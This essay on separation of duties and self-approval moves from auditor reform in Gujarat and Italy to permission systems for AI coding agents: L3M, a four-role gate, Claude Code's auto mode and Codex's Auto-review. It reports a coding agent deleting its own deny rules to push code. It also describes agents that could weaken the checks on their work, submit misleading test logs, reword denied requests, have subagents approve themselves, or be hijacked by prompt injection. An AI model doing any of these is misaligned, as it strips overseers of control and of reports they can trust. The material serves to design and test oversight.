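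The proposal may be reasonable, and every number in it is true. But if the operator sees only the new rate, the agent appears to have improved. Scoring the same 200 cases both ways shows that its work has not changed and that the whole difference comes from the 60 missing cases. A person can then read those cases and decide whether the requests were ambiguous. This is much easier than running two risk models at a bank, provided the operator has kept the original cases where the agent cannot edit them.

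The operator should also reconsider the 5% threshold, which it chose when the test still counted difficult cases. If the new test gives lower error rates for the same work, keeping the threshold at 5% relaxes the requirement without anyone having decided to relax it. Similarly, once JPMorgan's new model was in place, the bank's VaR limits allowed roughly twice as much risk, as measured by the old model.

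Whoever reviews the test should have nothing to gain from the agent passing. That rules out both the agent and a manager who has promised to cut the review staff by next month. The reviewer needs the scoring code as well as a description of it, and should try the code on cases with known answers, including some that the agent should fail. After approval, the agent should not be able to edit the code. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) records similar reforms by the directors, who asked for more systematic reports on model approvals and significant breaches of limits, and told management their expectations for the independence of risk staff.

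Timing is the easiest thing to control. If an agent fails a test, the operator can settle that failure under the same test before considering a new one. Sometimes the failure is the first sign that the old test is broken. The operator can then correct the test, but the agent's permissions should stay as they are until someone else has confirmed the fault. JPMorgan did the reverse in January 2012, when it raised the limit while waiting for the new model.

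## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Each industrial plant in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the outside auditor that measured its pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Many of the readings were false. The plants did not supply the data themselves, as the trader at Allfirst did for his risk limit, or design the measure, as the trading unit at JPMorgan did. In 2009, four economists and the regulator began a two-year experiment in which about half the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

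### How a plant could influence its own audit

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Every year, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited in three seasons, sampled the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The reports were meant to help the board decide whether a plant could go on operating as before, and a report that showed a violation could lead to a fine or closure.

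This is indirect self-approval, even though the auditor was a separate firm. A plant could look for a lenient auditor, make payment depend on the report's findings, and hire someone else the next year. An auditor known for leniency would get more work. The reports were not independent evidence, because a plant could largely determine the findings by choosing who wrote them.

The low prices suggest that auditors did little measuring. Plants outside the reform paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Plants still hired their own auditors, although the rules required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be stripped of their certificate for a false report.

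The board knew the reports were unreliable and mostly reviewed them as a formality. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board did nothing with them. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to act on the reports so that the data did not collect "dust in the archives", according to a Harvard Kennedy School (2016) teaching case. The audits were therefore a weak basis for the board's decisions when the experiment began. Plants still had reason to fear a bad report if the board believed it, because the board punished violations that its own inspectors found. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once.

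### The design

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
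| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | A random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, or *backchecks*. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges were certified for a different class of plant, so they did not compete for these plants' business.

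In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some control plants. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect anyone's pay or go to the board. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

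### What the auditors reported

The clearest example is particulate matter, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did.

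The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so the auditors had overstated the pollution from some clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors invented readings to save the expense of measuring, and chose numbers just under the limit because these would satisfy the client without looking suspicious.

Across all pollutants, 56% of backchecks in the control group were within legal limits, but auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often. Under the new system, this gap was 23 points smaller, a reduction of about 80%. It disappeared for air pollution and fell by about three-fifths for water. Some false reporting continued under the new system, as auditors put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

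In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system, so the difference between the systems did not come only from better auditors replacing worse ones. This estimate is less certain after adjusting for the plants' actual pollution, because far fewer readings had a matching backcheck.

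### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had the plants' pollution measured again. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the control group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be chance. The average improvement depended heavily on the dirtiest plants, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

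The board's enforcement habits probably explain this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. When pollution was below one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10% of cases. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

### Which change did the work

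The researchers introduced the changes as a package because the sample was too small to test them one at a time, and because they doubted that some of them would work alone. Without random assignment, an auditor would still want to seem lenient to be hired again, and an auditor whose work was not backchecked could accept both the higher fee and a bribe. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

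The experiment supports some narrower conclusions. Auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the start of the first year, so random assignment, central payment and backchecks together had an effect before the accuracy bonus existed. When the bonus began, reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. The bonus probably contributed, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so something else that changed that season could have caused the rise.

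The evidence for the backchecks is weaker. Auditors who had recently had an unexpected backcheck at a control plant then reported more accurately at other control plants. Higher pay alone was probably not enough, since audit firms that earned the higher fee in the new system kept misreporting for clients in the old one. The experiment provides no separate evidence on random assignment or central payment, so it can't show that random assignment alone stops false reporting.

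### A test of random selection in Italy

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Towns used to appoint the accountants who audited their budgets. From December 2012, as each auditor's three-year term ended, a government office drew the replacement at random. The rules on pay stayed the same. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that changed early with towns still waiting. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns with a randomly drawn auditor repaid 9% more debt and improved their budget surplus by 8%, mainly by collecting more property tax.

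The effect was larger in towns whose previous auditor had been in a first term and could be reappointed. This suggests that the mayor's power to reappoint had made auditors lenient, though the new system also brought in many accountants who had never audited a town. Vannutelli also found larger effects where the auditor had more expertise, so an operator shouldn't accept a less competent auditor to get a more independent one.

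Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell. They took this as a sign of more honest accounts and tested it with Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in genuine figures. The accounts moved closer to the predicted pattern in central and southern Italy, but not in the country as a whole.

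The two studies disagree about which way the surplus moved, perhaps partly because they define it differently. Barone and colleagues also used a comparison group of towns in regions exempt from the reform, which Vannutelli considered unsuitable. Both studies found that changing who picks the auditor had effects even though pay did not change. But nobody redid a sample of the Italian audits, as the colleges did in Gujarat, so it is harder to tell whether the Italian auditors became more truthful.

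### What Gujarat did next

Gujarat adopted the main reforms across the state in 2015. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, the revised scheme included random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't choose them either.

The results seem to have been mixed. In 2022 India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019, mostly for large plants. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes air readings that did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six of the audit reports calculated total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. The board had not asked the auditors about the missing figures, and 105 of its 513 posts were vacant. Random assignment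 can't make up for a regulator that doesn't follow up, though these findings don't prove that auditors were lying again.

India's national environmental audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Elsewhere it is still common for the audited party to choose and pay the auditor, as project developers do in the carbon offset market. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports new research that attributes these auditors' failures to both the money and an unconscious bias towards the client.

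### Choosing the reviewer of an AI agent

A reviewer model earns no fee and has no career, so the Gujarat problem might disappear, and one study offers some support for this. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine current models estimate figures in a fictional company's accounts for a human auditor. The company's finance chief then objected, without new evidence, that the estimate was too high. No model lowered its estimate significantly. When the finance chief also hinted at a job for the human auditor, nearly all the models referred the matter to someone more senior.

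The finance chief could only argue with the model, but a plant in Gujarat could replace its auditor. Letting someone choose the reviewer can make reviews more lenient even if the reviewers have no motives. Suppose an operator has three reviewer models, which wrongly approve 2%, 6% and 25% of harmful requests. If the operator picks one at random for each request, the average error rate is 11%. If the agent can choose, and learns which reviewer refuses least often, the error rate rises to 25%. Engineers who are tired of having their agent blocked could make the same choice, and might think they were picking the reviewer with the fewest false alarms.

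An agent can also effectively dismiss a reviewer by discarding a denial and starting a new review. To prevent this, the operator can assign the reviewer before the agent makes its request and keep every verdict. Anyone who wants to replace the reviewer should have to ask someone who isn't waiting for the agent's work. Drawing reviewers at random helps less if they are all instances of one model, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

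Fees matter again when a company hires people to audit its AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and limits on the other services that auditors may sell to the company. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) goes further and favours having a regulator choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund, which is closer to the reforms tested in Gujarat.

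Backchecks carry over well to AI agents because an agent's reviewer makes many decisions. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten readings had about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none would be backchecked. If a reviewer model wrongly approves 200 requests, a random check of 2% of its approvals has about a 98% chance of including at least one of these mistakes. To recognise the mistake, the checker then has to examine the files and commands involved, not just the reviewer's explanation.

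A backcheck may also deter a human auditor, who could lose future work. An operator can't count on deterring a model, but can use the checks to measure the reviewer's error rate and retrain or replace it if the rate is too high. The checks come after approval, so they don't protect against a single irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, and someone has to check those requests beforehand.

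Auditors under both systems in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. Only the backchecks were unannounced. If an operator waits until an agent has finished its actions before choosing which ones to recheck, the agent can't know in advance which those will be.

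## L3M and a four-role gate that stop an agent granting itself permissions

Rusnak and the JPMorgan traders influenced the figures behind their risk limits because they could not rewrite the limits themselves. A coding agent can sometimes rewrite its own permission settings, because it usually runs on the computer that stores them and its job is mostly editing files.

Bosch (2026), in *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges*, describes this happening in an ordinary session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Bosch wanted to review all work before it left the computer, so the settings file contained *deny rules*, which tell Claude Code to refuse certain commands. Two of these rules stopped the agent from pushing code to a shared server. When the pushes failed, Bosch asked how to change the settings, "or just do the bash to give you full permission right now". The agent deleted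 both rules, pushed two pieces of work, and offered to put the rules back.

This is one user's account, and the request was ambiguous. Bosch had also asked the agent to write the deny rules, so it had edited that file on request before. The agent may well have done what a helpful assistant would do. But a deny rule offers little protection if the agent can delete it whenever it reads a sentence as permission. Bosch also cites two earlier reports, from November 2025 and January 2026, by users who deliberately tested the permission system and found that the agent could still edit its settings.

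Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, describes stricter handling. Claude Code treats its own configuration files as protected, and users cannot approve changes to them in advance with a general rule. Depending on the mode, the user or a reviewer model decides on each change, except in the mode that skips permission checks, where changes go through. An optional setting stops the agent's file-editing tools from changing settings files in any mode.

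A downloaded project raises a similar problem because it can include its own settings file. If that file could turn on automatic approval, whoever wrote it would decide how much another person's agent may do unsupervised. Hightower (2026), in *Claude Code*, writes, "A cloned repository cannot grant itself auto mode." Anthropic confirms that Claude Code ignores an instruction to turn on automatic approval in a project's settings file.

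Blocking the agent's own edits is not always enough. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *When Answering Is Administering* that a party trusted only to answer Claude Code's permission prompts could change the rules that govern later answers, and that the settings do not record who wrote a rule. Two designs from September 2026 go further by moving the permission records out of the agent's reach.

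### Grants the agent cannot write

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that they built at Amazon. It is a *harness*, the software around a language model that turns the model's requests into actions. They trust the harness but not the model. They assume that a malicious web page has already persuaded the model to do whatever the page says, and ask how much harm the model could then do.

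L3M keeps each agent's grant in Git, the system most programmers use to store versions of their files. A human can change a grant by editing a file and saving the new version. The agent cannot read or write anything in the folder that holds its grant.

When an agent starts, the harness reads its grant and creates a *capability token* for each permission. A tool must supply the token to carry out an operation, and the token contains the limits on that operation. The network token, for example, lists the websites the agent may contact. If the grant includes no network access, the harness creates no network token and doesn't offer the model any tool that needs one. Even if a malicious page leads the model to try to send a file somewhere, the model has no way to send it.

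In L3M, the operation requires the token, so a tool written without it does not compile. A simpler harness could look up the agent's permissions before every action, but a programmer who adds a new tool might forget the lookup.

### A parent, a child and a grandchild

An agent in L3M can start other agents to share its work. Without a limit on these helpers' permissions, an agent that lacked a permission could start a helper that had it and act through the helper. The harness therefore compares the helper's requested grant with the starting agent's recorded grant. If any part of the request exceeds the recorded grant, the harness refuses the whole request instead of trimming it.

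Suppose a human starts an agent that is allowed to edit the billing code, contact websites X and Y, and make 1,000 calls to a language model.

| Agent | Requested grant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Billing code, site X, 300 calls | Admitted |
| Grandchild, first request | Billing code, sites X and Y, 100 calls | Refused, because the child may not contact Y |
| Grandchild, second request | Billing code, site X, 100 calls | Admitted |

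The calls come out of the lender's own allowance. The parent has 700 left, the child 200 and the grandchild 100, which still adds up to 1,000.

Grants can also change later, and the harness checks each change against the grant of whoever makes it. The parent could therefore give the grandchild access to site Y, which the child lacks. By default, agents can message all their ancestors, so the grandchild could ask the parent for this access. This makes indirect self-approval possible, because the grandchild can argue for its own grant. But L3M limits what the grandchild can gain, since the parent can't grant permissions it doesn't have.

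### What the proofs cover

Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their theorems are about the code that actually runs, and a change that breaks one prevents the program from building. Most of the theorems depend only on Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks each step of a proof. Each theorem has limits.

| What the theorem establishes | What it rests on | What it leaves open |
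|---|---|---|
| No agent makes a grant to itself | The kernel, for all grant records that agents can produce through L3M | Changes made by a human, or from outside the harness |
| A child's grant at the start never exceeds its parent's | The kernel, for the same records | Later grants, which only the issuer's own grant limits |
| The harness creates a token only for a permission in the grant | The kernel | Forged tokens, which an automatic check of the code blocks without a proof |
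| A group of agents cannot spend more than the first agent's budget | The kernel, for one round of lending | Later loans and repayments |
| A tool that an agent writes for itself uses only approved components | The kernel, for components the tool names directly | The software that loads the tool, which L3M trusts |
| By default, every action that L3M can neither undo nor limit in advance goes to review | The kernel | Whether the review is any good, and whether a human has turned it off |

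The theorem covering the whole family of agents limits every descendant to the first agent's stored grant plus each ancestor's own branches and message permissions. Eisenach and colleagues prove with a counterexample that the first agent's stored grant alone is not a sufficient limit, because a child may receive access to its parent's own working branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list.

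A more serious exception is a permission called "wild". It gives an agent a command line with no *sandbox*, meaning no operating-system restrictions on which files and networks its commands can reach. The agent can then reach its own grant, and Eisenach and colleagues call the review of each such command "the only wall". This permission is off by default in new grants.

Each theorem covers a single check. The designers argue that the checks work together as intended but have not proved this for the whole system.

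Agents can also help improve L3M, which creates a problem like the one at JPMorgan. A change that breaks a theorem won't build unless it also rewrites the theorem. An agent improving the harness could seem to succeed by weakening a theorem or editing the program that scores its work. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than that agent to hold the specification and the scoring criteria.

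### Tying an approval to an exact text

Even if only a human can approve a file, an agent might change it afterwards. L3M prevents this with a *hash*, a short string calculated from the file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody can, in practice, find different contents that give the same one. The widely used SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3.

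L3M applies this to Makefiles, which list the commands for building a program. An agent may edit a Makefile, but only a human can approve it. On approval, L3M hashes the Makefile together with the files it includes and the scripts it calls, and stores the hash where no agent can write. If the agent later changes even one character, the hash no longer matches, and L3M won't run the file until a human approves the new version.

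The hash settles which text the human approved. It can't show whether the human understood the text, or read past the first screen.

### What L3M costs, and how its reviews end

L3M lets an agent act without review when it can undo the action, or when a token limits the action in advance. Other actions go to a reviewer model, which sees the proposed call and the agent's stated reason. If the reviewer objects, the agent can withdraw the call, choose a safer tool or write a defence. A human decides only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree.

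Eisenach and colleagues tried this on 37 programming tasks. The reviewer immediately judged about two-thirds of command-line calls safe. When the agent defended a call the reviewer had objected to, the reviewer accepted it about nine times in ten. Only 2.4% of reviewed calls ended in a disagreement for a human to settle. The tasks were ordinary programming work, so most of the defences were probably sound, but the figures don't distinguish correct defences from merely persuasive ones. The designers describe review as "defence in depth, not a boundary".

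The agent solved 27.0% of the tasks within three attempts when it had only the tools that need no review, and 41.7% when it had a command line. Claude Code, running the same model with its permission checks off, solved 59.5%, although L3M's designers had not yet tuned it for performance. An operator who wants more tasks solved has a reason to grant the command line, but then depends more on the reviewer.

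### A gate between the agent and the computer

The L3M experiments measured how much work an agent could still do under restrictions, not how many attacks the restrictions stopped. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured attacks on a smaller system with four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate checks the draft against 17 written rules and allows it, denies it or asks a human. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor regularly reviews the record of what happened. If the human doesn't answer in time, the system denies the action.

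The gate is ordinary software, so the agent can't change its decisions by arguing, and the same request gets the same answer whichever model sent it. The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the record.

An approval in this system covers the exact contents of a file, and the executor can use it only once. Jing added each condition after a test showed it was necessary. The first version tied an approval to the description of an action, so an agent could get a file approved and then replace it. Two of seven such replacements deleted a decoy file. Once the executor hashed the file before running it, none of the seven ran.

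An approval can become unsafe to reuse even if the command hasn't changed. Suppose that at noon a human approves a command that empties a temporary folder. By five o'clock, the folder may hold the only copy of someone's work. An earlier version of the system left approvals valid after use and blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse them. Once each approval expired on first use, the system blocked all such attempts.

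### Results on 313 cases

Jing tested eight variants of the system on 313 cases. The cases were 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised dangerous operations, 31 attempts to tamper with an approved action or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. The main measure uses only 117 of the disguised operations, because the other five could not have run on any system. Five of the variants show how the protection built up.

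| Protection | Disguised attacks that got through, of 117 |
|---|---|
| None | 115 (98.3%) |
| Written rules for commands | 51 (43.6%) |
| All four roles | 36 (30.8%) |
| All four roles, with a hash check before a file runs | 36 (30.8%) |
| The same, with a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) |

The hash check made no difference here because it guards against changes after approval. In the 31 tampering cases, it raised the share of attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

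The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past everything else. Jing warns against crediting the four roles with that improvement. A sandbox limits the damage when the approver gets it wrong, but it doesn't separate duties between the party that requests an action and the party that approves it. The final system stopped 106 attacks. The written rules alone had already stopped 64 and the sandbox added 27, so the rest of the four-role design accounts for only 15.

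The 7.7% is also less certain because it relies on a simulation of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that tested it took effect, or 7.6%. The close match is partly luck, since the simulation had predicted five entirely different attacks would take effect. Only one of the five that did was a clear escape from the sandbox. A separate comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. When Jing turned it off, 45 of 88 commands that it had refused or would have faced went from refused to executed, and none went the other way.

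The full system denied 6 of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox allowed changes in a smaller part of the computer than the gate did. Making the two areas match might allow some of these tasks. All the tests ran on one Windows computer, so the rates could differ elsewhere.

### Telling the agent to ask first

Instead of using this software, an operator could instruct the model to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave that instruction to three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) and asked each to judge 150 of the cases five times. The models permitted the operation in 349 of the 447 readable answers about openly dangerous operations (78.1%).

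That figure should be read with care because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, reasoning that an agent working alone might confirm its own request. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, so it was counted as permitting every dangerous operation, although it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its answers, and a person at the keyboard could have said no. The same rule applied to the software gate, so it doesn't by itself explain the gap between the two approaches.

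The models were also inconsistent, with repeated answers to the same case agreeing only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to make answers least random. The instruction disrupted normal tasks less than the gate and sandbox did, and Claude Opus 5 held up only 1 of the 30 normal tasks. But an instruction leaves the same model to make the request and decide on it, so it doesn't separate those duties.

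### What the human had to go on

L3M and the four-role gate both make it hard for an agent to change its own grant or swap an approved file for another, but neither can ensure that a human has good reasons for approving.

Under L3M, Agent A from the billing example could not add production access to its own grant or start a helper with that access. But the manager could still believe the agent's misleading test log and change the grant by hand, and this would not violate any of L3M's theorems.

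L3M could at least give the manager better evidence. The harness keeps its own log of every tool call and result, and the agent can't alter it. If A ran the tests through L3M's tools, that log would include the failed runs that A's own log left out. But the manager would have to check the harness's log, and A would still have chosen which tests to run.

A record outside the agent's reach can also have gaps. In an early version of Jing's system, about 10% of entries disappeared without an error message when two programs wrote to the record at once, and 31% did when eight programs wrote at once. Making the programs take turns fixed the problem. Until then, an auditor could have mistaken a failed run for a clean one because the entry recording the failure was missing.

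The same weakness affects approvals of single actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that if the agent writes the text of an approval request, "the human approves a description rather than an action". It cites a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial use relied on some kind of approval while the agent was working. L3M shows the human the proposed call as well as the agent's reason and the reviewer's verdict. This helps when the command is short, but when it is long, a busy human may still rely on the agent's reason.

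Jing leaves this problem out of the experiment, along with collusion between agents, and remarks that "humans are persuadable". In one test, an agent that had been refused asked, unprompted, for wider access. The system denied the request because nobody was there to approve it. With a person present, the result would have depended on how convincing the request was, which Jing did not test.

One way to limit persuasion is to limit how much the agent can write. Eisenach and colleagues describe a pattern in which a model with no permissions reads an untrusted web page and answers a set question about it. A program then passes on only "yes", "no" or "unclear". The answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, so instructions on the page can't reach the agent that acts on it. A manager could collect answers about A's work in the same way. But granting a permission is itself a yes-or-no decision,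 and a single false "yes" may be enough for A to obtain it.

### Who may publish what the grantor reads

Separation of duties can also apply to the documents used to make a decision. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for managing the company policies and reference material that AI agents read. In its "governed" mode, nobody may publish a version of a document that they wrote, even if they are authorized to approve other people's. The server enforces this rule, so modifying the client software doesn't bypass it.

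For example, if an agent drafted a policy that made a passing test log enough for production access, the rule would stop the agent from putting that policy into force alone. ContextNest also links the versions of each document in a chain, where every hash covers the author, the date and the previous version. Later changing the recorded author breaks the chain from that point on, which reveals the tampering but doesn't prevent it.

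The governed mode is off by default, and without it an author can publish alone. ContextNest controls what agents read and leaves their permission to act to other software. Sulpovar and colleagues also exclude cases where a reviewer approves false information or one party impersonates another. The rule checks only that the author and the publisher have different identities, and ContextNest usually identifies people by their email addresses. An agent that controlled two accounts could therefore write a policy with one and publish it with the other.

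## Claude Code and Codex, and what the approver of an agent's requests reads

L3M and the four-role gate both leave some requests to a person's judgement. People who use coding agents may face dozens of these requests a day, and in 2026 the makers of two popular agents began using a model to review them. Anthropic introduced *auto mode* in Claude Code, and OpenAI introduced *Auto-review* in Codex. Both systems separate the agent that makes a request from the model that approves it, but they differ in how much of the agent's own account the reviewer reads.

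### How a coding agent asks for approval

In Manual mode, Claude Code waits for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit the project and run ordinary commands without approval. It requests approval when it needs to go outside the sandbox, for example to contact a website. Each approval is a small permission grant, usually for one action.

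Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. These figures don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design.

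What users do to avoid the prompts is better evidence of *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop examining requests after seeing too many. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which is nearly the same as approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a "sizable minority" of similar Python rules in OpenAI's internal use of Codex.

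*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and a reviewer model that users could barely inspect or control.

### Auto mode, step by step

Auto mode first sorts actions into three tiers, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

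| Tier | Actions | Who reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule | Nobody |
| 2 | Editing files inside the project | Nobody, because the user can inspect the changes later |
| 3 | Everything else, including commands, web requests and starting other agents | The reviewer model |

Auto mode ignores the user's very broad permission rules, such as one allowing any Python program to run, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the reviewer.

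The reviewer model works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before making a final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also lets through some harmful actions that the first would have stopped. On a separate set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, the share missed was 6.6% with the first stage alone and 17% with both.

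The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to cancel it. The reviewer should block this, because the user never identified that job and it may belong to someone else.

After a denial in Claude Code, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code brings in the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Without such limits, an agent could keep rewording a request until the reviewer approved it by mistake.

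### Removing the agent's explanation

Before auto mode's reviewer reads the session, the software removes the agent's messages to the user and its descriptions of its commands. It also removes *tool outputs*, the results the agent gets when it runs a command or opens a file. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic wanted the reviewer to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said", because an agent could write a persuasive but false argument for its request.

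Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel an old test job on a group of shared computers. The agent lists the jobs and picks number 734, which belongs to a colleague named Dana.

| Text in the session | Who or what produced it | Auto mode's reviewer | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my old test job" | The user | Reads it | Reads it |
| A list showing that Dana owns job 734 | The scheduling software | Does not read it | Usually reads it |
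| "Job 734 is your old test job, so I'll cancel it" | The agent | Does not read it | Reads it |
| The command to cancel job 734 | The agent | Reads it | Reads it |

Auto mode protects its reviewer from the agent's incorrect explanation by withholding it, but it also withholds the list that would have exposed the mistake. The list is mostly independent evidence, because the agent chose what to look up but did not write the answer. Without the list, the reviewer cannot tell whether the number 734 came from a search or the agent made it up.

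Anthropic accepts this drawback mainly because tool outputs can contain *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file to take control of an agent. A reviewer that never reads tool outputs can't follow instructions planted in them. A separate program scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

Anthropic also varied how much the reviewer saw. The reviewer did worse on the cases of overreach when it also saw the agent's messages and the tool outputs. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest harmful ones but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more chance to influence the decision. It gave no figures for this comparison, and it added the messages and the outputs together, so the result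 doesn't show how much harm the messages do by themselves.

Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of the missing facts, while still withholding the agent's account of them. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the software now shows the reviewer the current state of the project. Before the agent sends code elsewhere, the software checks whether the destination is public or private. Anthropic made changes of this kind after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The share of attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%, including both the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had kept back.

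### When one agent gives instructions to another

A Claude Code agent can start *subagents* and give each one a task. In a subagent's session, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. The reviewer relies on user messages to decide what the user authorised, so this substitution would undermine the review without other changes.

For example, suppose a user asks why a shared disk is full. The main agent starts a subagent and tells it to delete every file older than a month. When the subagent tries to delete the files, its reviewer finds an explicit instruction to do so. That instruction came from the main agent, not the user, so the main agent has supplied the evidence for its subagent's permission. This is indirect self-approval, even though a separate model reviews the deletion.

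Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction before the subagent receives it, while the user's original question is still available for comparison, and can refuse to pass it on. It reviews again when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read took control of it, but this second review can only attach a warning to the results. Anthropic says that in newer versions of Claude Code, the reviewer also checks messages between agents. L3M can compare two recorded lists of permissions, but auto mode has to judge whether an instruction goes beyond what the user asked for, which is much less certain.

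### What Codex's reviewer reads

Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer on separation-of-duties grounds. Training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat the need for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer's only task is to decide whether a particular action should go ahead.

Codex's reviewer reads much more than auto mode's. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, lists the reviewer's inputs as the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, relevant actions and tool outputs, and the exact request. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning.

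The reviewer also appears to receive the agent's written justification for the request. In *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, Cunningham (2026) describes a change to Codex's public source code that stopped the software from passing this justification a second time when an action was retried, but left it in the structured description of the action. The change dates from March 2026, the month before OpenAI released Auto-review.

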